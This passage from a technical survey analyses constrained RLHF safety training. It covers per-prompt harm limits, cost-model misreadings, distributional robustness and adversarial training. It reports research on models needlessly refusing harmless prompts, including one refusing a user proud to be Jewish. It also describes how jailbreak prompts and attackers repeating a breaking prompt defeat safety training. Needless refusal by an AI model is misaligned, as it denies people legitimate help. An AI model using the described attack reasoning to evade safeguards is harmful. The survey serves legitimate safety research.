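The hair-color network made almost no mistakes on its training photographs, but it misclassified 59 percent of the new photographs in its worst group. When a network fits its training data this well, both the average loss and the worst group's loss are close to zero on that data, so further training has almost no error left to reduce.

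Stopping training early undid much of the damage. The bird network then classified only 74.2 percent of its worst training group correctly, but it did better on new images than the network that had classified that whole group correctly. Early stopping worked only with the worst-group objective. With ordinary average-loss training, it left worst-group test accuracy at 6.7, 25.0 and 66.0 percent on the three tasks.

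Language models may generalise better than these classifiers. After RePO training, for example, the cost model scored only about 4 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses to held-out prompts as unsafe, but those prompts came from a familiar dataset.

### What theory promises about unseen prompts

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that must hold with probability one over a distribution of examples. A developer with only a sample can enforce them only on the sampled examples. The paper proves that the resulting model will very probably meet the constraints on all but a small share of the same distribution, under certain conditions that include a limit on the complexity of the model class.

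This guarantee again depends on the training mixture. If the policy breaks the limit on 0.1 percent of the training mixture, and prompts can become up to 50 times as common in deployment, it could break the limit on up to 5 percent of deployment prompts. An attacker who finds one prompt that breaks the limit can send that prompt every time.

Boero and colleagues also give a purely mathematical example in which a sample gives very little information about the right solution. The example can naturally be interpreted in terms of safety. Suppose $\theta$ measures how permissive a policy is, and each prompt has a maximum safe level of permissiveness $x$ between 0 and 1. The developer wants $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible without exceeding $x$ on any prompt. If $x$ can come arbitrarily close to 0, only $\theta=0$ is safe on every prompt.

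With $N$ sampled prompts, the developer sets $\theta$ to the lowest tolerance in the sample, which is too permissive for about one new prompt in $N$. If the tolerances are spread evenly, $\theta$ is also about $1/N$. But if the strictest prompts are extremely rare, $\theta$ may shrink only in proportion to $1/\log N$, so going from a thousand prompts to a million roughly halves it. The policy breaks the limit on few prompts in both cases, but in the second it stays far from the safe setting.

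There is still no general answer to when a model that meets a sample of requirements will also meet new ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) studies this question, describing each requirement as a loss, a distribution of examples and an acceptable threshold, but it doesn't give a general answer for models as flexible as neural networks.

They do show how to test a finished model. A per-prompt constraint fits their framework if each prompt counts as one requirement and each sampled response as one example. The developer draws fresh prompts, samples several responses to each, and accepts the model only if its measured harm rate is within the limit on every prompt. With 600 prompts and 35 responses to each, a model has at most a 5 percent chance of passing if its true harm rate exceeds the limit by more than 10 percentage points on more than 1 percent of prompts.

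That takes 21,000 responses, far fewer than the million needed to certify 1,000 prompts individually, but the guarantee is looser and the test can reject good policies. If the limit is 1 percent, a single harmful response among 35 fails a prompt, so a policy with a harm rate of 0.1 percent on every prompt would almost certainly fail the test. If failures lead the developer to retrain the policy, the next test needs new prompts. The result holds only for the distribution that supplied the prompts.

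Theory about RLHF itself is more encouraging, but it concerns averages. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that a policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ training examples, so quadrupling the data halves it. The proof requires the data to cover the relevant features, and an unfamiliar kind of prompt may well break that condition.

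### When the cost model misreads a response

Even on a training prompt, the constraint limits a learned score, not harm itself. To test how far the two can differ, Pandit and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from their own test set and generated responses with the Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF policies. They scored all the responses with both projects' cost models, and human experts then judged the responses.

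| Policy | Cost model | Responses marked safe | Of these, safe according to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 |

The experts judged at least 714 of the Safe RLHF responses safe, so the Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 of them as unsafe. Its safe labels were about as accurate as those of the CS-RLHF cost model. On these responses, the experts disagreed with 8 of the 94 safe labels from the Safe RLHF model and 72 of the 786 from the CS-RLHF model, about 9 percent in each case. Wrong safe labels are the dangerous errors for a safety constraint, because a harmful response scored as safe incurs no penalty.

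Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. A score near 1 means that, by a judge's ratings, the policy answered the harmless prompts and refused the harmful ones. The Safe RLHF responses scored 0.89 from humans, 0.91 from the CS-RLHF cost model and 0.07 from the Safe RLHF cost model. The CS-RLHF responses scored 0.92, 0.96 and 0.32, in the same order.

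They attribute the low scores to keyword sensitivity. In one of their examples, a policy refuses to help someone obtain sensitive government information and calls the method "dangerous and unethical". The Safe RLHF cost model scored this refusal as unsafe. On XSTest, it identified only 14 correct refusals by the Safe RLHF policy, while humans counted 179. So the cost model often flagged both refusals and harmless answers as unsafe.

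### Why do other tests give such different results?

Peng and colleagues reported that a cost model rated 90.58 percent of the responses from Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca-7B as safe. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, the figure was 9.4 percent. A worse policy cannot explain most of this gap, because humans judged at least 71 percent of the responses in that test safe.

The prompts are a more likely explanation. Peng and colleagues used held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which comes from the same project as the cost model. Pandit and colleagues' test set includes role-play, indirect requests, jailbreak prompts and questions about ethics. These may produce text unlike the cost model's training data. Peng and colleagues avoided using their cost model on unfamiliar prompts for this reason.

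A small shift in the scores could have had a large effect. Pandit and colleagues list scores of 0.70 for the refusal above and 0.80 for a harmless answer about a lock in a novel. If these are raw scores, both are barely on the unsafe side of zero, on a scale where Liu and colleagues measured a spread of about 10 points.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the use of rankings. Five responses to one prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safe/unsafe labels, so the comparisons can push the cost of the less safe of two safe responses above zero. This can happen, but it is unlikely to be the main cause here, because the cost models of Dai and colleagues also learned from rankings and still put between 84.5 and 95.6 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero.

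The two groups may also have used different versions of the cost model, and their results do not separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the prompts. Either way, high accuracy on familiar text is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar text. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theoretical account of deep learning, makes the same point about preference models, which can be highly accurate on held-out data and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

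### How training can magnify the errors

A cost model can look accurate before training and be less accurate afterwards, because training changes which responses it scores. Suppose the reference model can respond to a harmful prompt in three ways. As in the earlier examples, complying has a reward 2 points higher than refusing, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Cost model's verdict | Reference model | Best policy without a constraint | Best policy with a per-response constraint |
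|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Safe | 50% | 12% | 58% |
| Compliance, correctly scored | Unsafe | 45% | 79% | 0% |
| Compliance, misread | Safe | 5% | 9% | 42% |

About 9 percent of the reference model's responses that the cost model scores as safe are actually harmful, close to the error rate in the human test. The constraint removes the harmful compliance that the cost model flags. The harmful compliance it misses keeps its higher reward, so its share grows to 42 percent while the cost model still scores every response as safe.

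In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) call this kind of error reward shift. The reward model learns from the responses of earlier policies, but training applies it to those of the current one. Their bound sums this error, the sampling error from a finite number of prompts and responses, and an error from approximating the KL penalty.

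Training against a cost model does not inevitably magnify its errors. Humans rejected 6 percent of the CS-RLHF policy's safe-looking responses, compared with 9 percent for the Safe RLHF policy, even though the CS-RLHF policy had trained against the same cost model. A developer can also label new responses from the trained policy and update the cost model, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds, which corrects errors on the prompts the developer has. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their models may stop being safe as jailbreak prompts evolve.

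### When no useful answer meets the limit

False alarms matter more under a per-prompt constraint than under an average one. Suppose the cost model mistakenly scores a good answer to one harmless prompt at +5 and scores the answers to 99 other prompts at −6. The average is −5.89, which meets an expected-cost limit of 0, so the policy can keep the good answer. A per-prompt constraint with the same limit forces the policy to change that answer, perhaps to a refusal. If the cost model also flags refusals, the policy may have no way to meet the limit.

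One remedy, used by Boero and colleagues, is to let each example exceed its limit by an amount $u$ and add a penalty of $\gamma u$ to the training objective. They show that this corresponds to capping each example's multiplier at $\gamma$, which is easy to do in practice. Because the penalty is proportional to the excess, training tends to relax a few constraints and leave the rest in force.

They tested the method on a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. Most training problems came from the MBPP benchmark, and far fewer came from another benchmark, HumanEval. Compared with training on the average loss, the capped version raised test accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0 percent and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7 percent. This is evidence that constraints on individual examples can help on new examples from the same sources.

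However, a multiplier reaches the cap where the constraint conflicts most with the objective relative to how common the example is, so training first allows violations on rare, difficult prompts, which are good targets for an attacker. A developer may prefer to let the model refuse those prompts and relax only the constraints on prompts that people have checked and found harmless.

### How often do models refuse harmless prompts?

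Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured needless refusals and harmful answers in 21 open-weight models, many of them small or a few years old. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts resembling dangerous ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
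| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata-7B did badly on both and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, so a model can be safe on this benchmark without refusing many harmless prompts. The comparison does not show that a developer can tighten the constraint on a given model without making it refuse more harmless prompts, because these models differ in much more than strictness. The rates of harmful answers also varied considerably depending on the judge, while the refusal rates were stable.

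An average refusal rate can hide problems just as an average harm rate can. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. The related Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Current commercial models rarely fail the older tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six production models in August 2026 and found the classic suites "close to saturated". Developers can also train directly against needless refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a method that, on harmless prompts, averages one reward for a helpful answer and another from a language model that checks for refusals. The method needs a set of prompts already known to be harmless, so its effect on new ones again depends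 on generalisation.

### Does every model have a prompt that breaks it?

The most general objection concerns all possible prompts. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that safety training cannot protect against adversarial prompts if it makes a behavior rare without removing it.

They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

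$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ may be tiny before anyone writes a prompt. But a prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so the odds of the bad component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If the prompt consists of text that is much more typical of the bad component, this ratio grows with every sentence. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of the ratio by more than $\beta$ on average. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) They score behavior from −1 to +1, and prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's level, or below it, if the number of sentences is

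$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\beta$ at 10 and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than one sentence. Choosing the best of $n$ responses adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences, or about a quarter of a sentence when $n$ is 10.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an RLHF-trained model. They could not extract an actual bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text as the prompt. The original model began to behave the same way after roughly the predicted three sentences. The behaviors were traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much easier to produce than, say, accurate instructions for a weapon.

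### What the argument assumes

The theorem requires a bad component that keeps behaving badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one as the text grows. A non-zero probability of harm is not enough. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and gives a harmful response once in a billion times, no prompt can make harm more likely. Real models do respond to context, and the experiment suggests that the assumptions are reasonable for some behaviors, but that does not establish them for every kind of harm.

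The theorem also allows prompts of any length and covers only the next sentence of the response. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help, since a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt before it misbehaves. The gain is small if the required length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, and many useful tasks need long prompts. Their estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher for the RLHF model than for the pre-trained one, and they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with the right text.

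The theorem implies that no model satisfying its assumptions can keep its harm rate below a strict limit on every possible prompt, because some prompt will push the rate above it. A developer can still meet the limit on a smaller set of prompts, such as all those used in training.

Other impossibility results also depend on their assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) concludes that attackers will probably succeed unless the model's responses are concentrated in an extremely safe region. The paper considers this unrealistic because training text contains so much harmful material, but how far safety training can concentrate the responses is an empirical question. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that every safety policy can be evaded by some prompt, but the proof gives no method for finding one. The time needed to find a working prompt matters in practice, and the AI Security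 Institute's tests showed that it can differ 40-fold between models.

A filter outside the model can remove responses that training only makes rare. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts or responses can be computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that most attacks can evade a good filter.

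Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, measured how much harm remains after simple filtering. When a filter chose among up to 64 responses, the harm rate fell from 42 to 26 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 24 to 9 percent for one with 120 billion. Most of the improvement came with the first 16 responses. These numbers are weak evidence, because keyword lists determined both which response the filter chose and whether it counted as harmful. The theoretical floor disappears if the system can replace every doubtful response with a fixed refusal, though that brings back the problem of needless refusals. Dutt and colleagues state that their results do not make alignment impossible.

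### Which shifts does a per-prompt constraint cover?

Suppose a policy meets a limit $\tau$ on the harm rate for every prompt it trained on, according to its cost model. In deployment, let a share $\nu$ of the prompts be new, and let a share $\mu$ be training prompts on which the cost model misreads harmful responses as safe. The true average harm rate is then at most

$$(1-\nu-\mu)\,\tau+\nu+\mu.$$

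If people send only training prompts that the cost model scores correctly, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are zero and the bound is $\tau$, regardless of how often each prompt appears. If the limit $\tau$ is 1 percent, 5 percent of prompts are new and the cost model scores another 2 percent incorrectly, the bound rises to 7.9 percent. The true rate may be much lower if the policy generalises well, but the constraint alone does not ensure that. If an attacker repeats a single new or incorrectly scored prompt, the bound is 100 percent.

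## Does training against the tail or the worst mixture give a wider guarantee?

An expected-cost constraint covers one mixture of prompts, and a per-prompt constraint covers every mixture of the same prompts. A developer can aim for a guarantee between these two by limiting the cost of the worst responses or by training the policy for the worst of many mixtures. Both approaches can widen the guarantee, but only to new mixtures of prompts the developer already has.

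### How a tail limit changes the ideal policy

A limit on the tail average over the worst share $\alpha$ of prompts holds for every mixture in which no prompt becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common, by the duality from the earlier section. The table shows how such a limit affects training in the example where complying with a harmful prompt has a reward of 2. Every constraint limits the harm rate to 10 percent, and the entries give the best policy's compliance with harmful prompts.

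| Harmful share of the mixture | Limit on the average | Limit on the worst 20% of prompts | Limit on the worst 5% of prompts | Limit on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 88% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 88% | 88% | 50% | 10% |

If harmful prompts make up at least the chosen share of the mixture, the tail contains only harmful prompts, and the limit works like a per-prompt constraint. If they are rarer, harmless prompts fill the rest of the tail and dilute the average again.

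A limit on the average gives every prompt the same multiplier $\lambda$. A limit on the tail gives prompts above the tail's threshold a multiplier of $\lambda/\alpha$ and those below it a multiplier of zero. Prompts exactly at the threshold can have any multiplier in between.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu et al.) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the policy's cost distribution with the reference model's. RAD estimates each distribution by drawing prompts from the training mixture, sampling responses and scoring them with a cost model. The quantile $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of the responses stay at or below, so the worst tenth of responses lie above $Q(0.9)$. Ideally, the new policy's cost would be at or below the reference model's at every quantile, a relation called first-order stochastic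 dominance.

RAD's constraint approximates this with a single number:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ average to 1 and determine how much each quantile counts. One variant weights all quantiles equally. The tail-average variant gives the worst tenth of costs a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0. The power variant uses $3q^2$, which rises smoothly towards the worst costs.

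The formula counts only improvements. Suppose a policy lowers the cost by 12 points at the safest nine tenths of quantiles and raises it by 5 points at the worst tenth. With equal weights the total is 10.8, which satisfies a $\kappa$ of 10 even though the worst responses got worse. With tail-average weights the total is zero, and the policy fails. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted cost falls by at least $\kappa$ minus the weighted deteriorations, so the full guarantee requires that no quantile gets worse. They write that the deteriorations typically approach zero near the end of training, but they report only the difference between improvements and deteriorations.

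With equal weights, RAD's constraint is slightly weaker than a limit on the average, so in theory only unequal weights can make RAD stricter. The fall in mean cost equals improvements minus deteriorations, so a policy that lowers the mean by 10 points must have improvements of at least 10. The reference model's mean cost was about 0, and Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 in their comparison. A policy that met this limit would also meet RAD's constraint with equal weights, at least approximately.

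### How RAD compares with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF and with seven versions of RAD. They first used the training cost model to judge responses to held-out prompts from the dataset used for training. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark not used in training. The table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties.

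| RAD weighting | Safe responses, familiar prompts | HarmBench: RAD less harmful | HarmBench: Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 ± 5% | 38.0 ± 6.9% | 39.8 ± 8.4% |
| 90th percentile only | 88 ± 10% | 39.6 ± 10.6% | 31.8 ± 9.7% |
| Tail average, worst tenth | 97 ± 0% | 28.6 ± 7.8% | 24.9 ± 6.6% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3% | 34.2 ± 2.8% | 28.9 ± 13.4% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96 ± 0% | 24.7 ± 1.7% | 25.5 ± 8.1% |
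| Power | 96 ± 1% | 30.4 ± 2.0% | 20.7 ± 2.7% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1% | 28.0 ± 6.1% | 19.9 ± 2.2% |

On familiar prompts, the tail-average variant cut unsafe responses to 3 percent, from 7 percent with Safe RLHF. Its average cost was somewhat higher than Safe RLHF's and its tail-average cost was lower, which is the tradeoff its weights are meant to produce.

The HarmBench results are less clear. The power and exponential variants led Safe RLHF by about 10 and 8 percentage points, more than the variation between seeds would easily explain. The tail-average variant led by less than 4 points, well within that variation, and the equal-weight and Wang variants did not beat Safe RLHF. The variants also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

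The reward model rated answers from the equal-weight, Wang, power and exponential variants about as helpful as Safe RLHF's. The other three variants, including the tail-average one, scored lower. The power and exponential variants therefore achieved better results on HarmBench without a measured loss of helpfulness.

HarmBench is only one new mixture, and a good result on it doesn't guarantee good results on others. RAD still compares costs from the training mixture, and sorting them discards which prompt each cost belongs to. Suppose the reference model's responses have a cost of +5 on prompt A and −5 on all other prompts, while the new policy's have a cost of +4 on prompt B and −6 on all others. If A and B are equally common, the new policy is one point better at every quantile. But for a user who sends only B, the cost rises from −5 to +4.

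A fixed limit on the tail average would cover some new mixtures, but RAD sets its limit relative to the reference model's own tail. If the worst tenth of the reference model's costs average +15, a policy whose worst tenth averages +5 satisfies the constraint. Its mean cost could be as high as +5 in a mixture where some prompts are ten times as common.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, use the tail more directly. Their algorithm samples a batch of responses and at first updates the policy on all of them, so that the model also learns from good responses. It then gradually drops more of the better ones and trains only on those with the lowest rewards.

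They tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, with tasks such as finishing a movie review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's mean sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to ordinary coherent text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. When they kept the worst 20 percent of responses instead of the worst 40 percent, both reward and perplexity rose further. The method sets no limit on harm, so even a successful run does not guarantee that the policy is safe on any mixture.

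The tail can also mean the worst responses to each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that lets the user choose the size of the tail when the model answers. The objective averages over the tail for each prompt, then over the training prompts. This protects against an unlucky response but not against a new mixture of prompts. For the earlier policy with three kinds of prompts, the worst 2 percent of responses to each prompt have an average harm rate of 14.5 percent in the training mixture and 62 percent in the deployment mixture.

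### Training against the worst mixture

Another approach is to make the policy do well on every mixture near the training mixture. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measure nearness mainly by total variation distance, the share of prompts one would have to replace to turn one mixture into the other. With $p$ for the training mixture and $\rho$ for the largest distance allowed, the policy solves

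$$\max_\pi\;\min_{q:\,d(q,p)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

They train the reward model in the same way. In each step, the algorithm draws a batch, finds the weights within distance $\rho$ of equal weights that give the highest loss, and uses them in the update. In a batch of 100 with $\rho=0.2$, this moves all the weight from the 20 examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, whose weight rises from 1 to 21 percent. The policy step scores one sampled response per prompt, so the example with the most weight may have a difficult prompt or just an unlucky response.

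This method makes reward robust and has no cost constraint, but a developer could apply the same idea to harm rates. Suppose the average harm rate must stay below $\tau$ for every mixture within distance $\rho$. One of these mixtures takes a share $\rho$ from other prompts and gives it to prompt $x$. Therefore

$$c(x)\le\frac{\tau}{p(x)+\rho}\le\frac{\tau}{\rho}.$$

If the harm rate on the worst mixture is limited to 1 percent and the radius is 0.1, no training prompt can have a harm rate above 10 percent, however rare it is. A limit on the tail average gives no such bound for very rare prompts.

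In practice, training on batches cannot fully enforce this. With batches of 100 prompts, a prompt that makes up one hundred-thousandth of the mixture appears in about one batch in every thousand, and the algorithm cannot add weight to it in the others. Mandal and colleagues' convergence theorem for the policy step assumes that each prompt makes up at least some minimum share of the mixture. If that minimum is ten times smaller, the theorem requires batches a hundred times as large.

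They trained reward models based on Google's Gemma 2B and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. Accuracy by radius was as follows:

| Radius ρ | Reasoning | Safety | Average over four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 66.8% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 68.9% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 71.4% | 80.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 52.1% | 71.2% | 61.0% |
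| 1.0 | 44.7% | 48.2% | 46.4% |

The improvement at small radii came mostly from reasoning, and accuracy on safety did not improve. At a radius of 1, the reward model did worse than guessing.

A radius of 0.1 raised the policies' accuracy on two unfamiliar datasets, from 66.9 to 68.1 percent on the first and from 59.9 to 61.6 percent on the second. Most other radii made little difference. A version trained directly on ranked responses gained more on the second dataset, rising from 61.1 to 64.4 percent at a radius of 0.4. In a single run on RewardBench, the policy's accuracy on safety stayed between 38.5 and 41.2 percent at every radius, compared with 40.0 percent after ordinary training. This accuracy measures how often the policy gives the better response a higher probability, which is weak evidence of how often its own responses are harmful.

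### Changed prompts or wrong rewards?

Much of the work on robust alignment addresses errors in the reward rather than changes in the prompts. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that training and deployment have the same prompt distribution and study what happens when the reward model is wrong. In their experiment, training for the worst plausible reward was too pessimistic. The resulting policy's score peaked at 0.79 on a separate reward model that stood in for true quality, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary algorithm. Their method, which compares the policy with the best one available under the same plausible reward, reached 1.43.

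In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues also protect against a wrong objective. In their framework, constrained training takes its worst case over the multipliers, so a worst case can appear in the mathematics without any change of prompts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) addresses shifts in people's preferences, and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) reweights parts of a response. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reweights groups of prompts, but the groups are based on difficulty and the goal is better reasoning.

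### How large should the set of mixtures be?

The radius determines which shifts the guarantee covers. The table gives the sizes of four shifts from the training mixture in the three-kind example, where disguised harmful prompts make up 1 percent of that mixture. It lists each size in both total variation and KL divergence, another common measure.

| Deployment mixture | Total variation | KL divergence |
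|---|---|---|
| Disguised prompts rise to 1.9% | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Disguised prompts rise to 50% | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Only disguised prompts | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| One prompt with a training share of 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 | 11.5 |

A radius of 0.01 in total variation covers the first shift, which ordinary drift could easily cause. With a 1 percent limit on harm, that radius still allows a harm rate of 50 percent on the disguised prompts and 100 percent on a single very rare prompt. To keep the harm rate on a rare prompt to about 1 percent, the developer needs a radius close to 1. That radius includes practically every mixture of the training prompts, so the limit applies to each prompt separately.

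The right radius also depends on whose prompts it describes. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker who sends only disguised prompts and the rest follow the training mixture, the service's total traffic is about 0.001 away from that mixture, while the attacker's own prompts are 0.99 away. A radius that is correct for total traffic can therefore be useless against the attacker.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse this choice for a policy or model trained on one distribution and used on another. In their bound, a larger radius for the set of mixtures reduces the error from mixtures outside it but adds a penalty for caution. They note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so the developer needs some information about the shift. Worst-case training works best when the size of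 the shift is known but its direction is not.

Li and colleagues compare it with robust satisficing, which limits how quickly the expected loss may grow as the distribution moves away from the training one, rather than setting a radius. This can work better when the developer knows the direction of the shift but greatly underestimates its size. Attacks fit this case fairly well, since they move the mixture towards the most harmful prompts by an unknown amount. However, Li and colleagues tested the two methods on inventory problems, not on language models.

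### What each constraint covers

The next table compares the constraints, assuming that the cost model is right and that training fully enforces each constraint. The last column combines theory with the experiments described so far, which used different models and measures.

| Constraint | Guarantee | Deployment mixtures covered | Cost in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Mean cost within the limit | The training mixture | Allows the most policies, though Safe RLHF still lowered reward in one comparison |
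| RAD, if no quantile gets worse | Every cost quantile at or below the reference model's | The training mixture; elsewhere, only a bound from the reference model's tail | None measured for four weightings; lower reward for three, including the tail average |
| Tail average over the worst share α of prompts | Mean cost within the limit | Mixtures in which no training prompt is more than 1/α times as common | Grows as α shrinks |
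| Worst mixture within radius ρ | Mean cost within the limit | Mixtures of training prompts within distance ρ | Small gains in accuracy at low radii, collapse of the reward model at high ones |
| Per-prompt | Mean cost within the limit on each prompt | Every mixture of the covered prompts | Some prompts may have no useful answer that passes |

The mean cost in the table is the probability of harm only if the developer uses harm rates instead of signed scores.

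### Prompts that reweighting cannot reach

None of these constraints covers a prompt that is missing from training. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives the worst mixture for KL divergence. This mixture multiplies each prompt's training share by a factor that grows with its loss, so a share of zero stays zero however high the loss is. The ideal attacker's distribution in the section on drift has the same form.

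A Wasserstein distance can get around this because it measures how far the prompts themselves would have to move, so the worst mixture can include new prompts close to the old ones. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the shifts covered depend on the type of set as well as its radius, and that the chosen distance may not match what people regard as similar. For example, a disguised request may have the same purpose as a plain one but share almost no words with it.

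Developers can also add new prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper starts with a method that trains a model to refuse harmful requests even under the worst small changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, the method cut the success rate of random alterations to harmful prompts from 99 percent to zero. But natural-sounding prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given harmful answer, still succeeded for 88 percent of the harmful behaviors tested.

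Hu and colleagues then added prompts of this kind to training, and the success rate fell to 32 percent. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 cut the rate from 54 to 22 percent. At the same level of compliance with harmless requests, the model resisted 78 percent of these attacks after training on the most effective prompts, compared with 39 percent after training on an equal number of the least effective ones.

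The wider coverage did not make Llama more cautious than the narrower training had. Both versions scored 0.46 for compliance on XSTest, down from 0.66 before training. But the improvement probably looks larger than it would be against other attacks, because the training and test prompts came from the same kind of generator. When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts alone, without the worst-case changes, similar prompts succeeded 23 percent of the time, but random alterations succeeded 88 percent.
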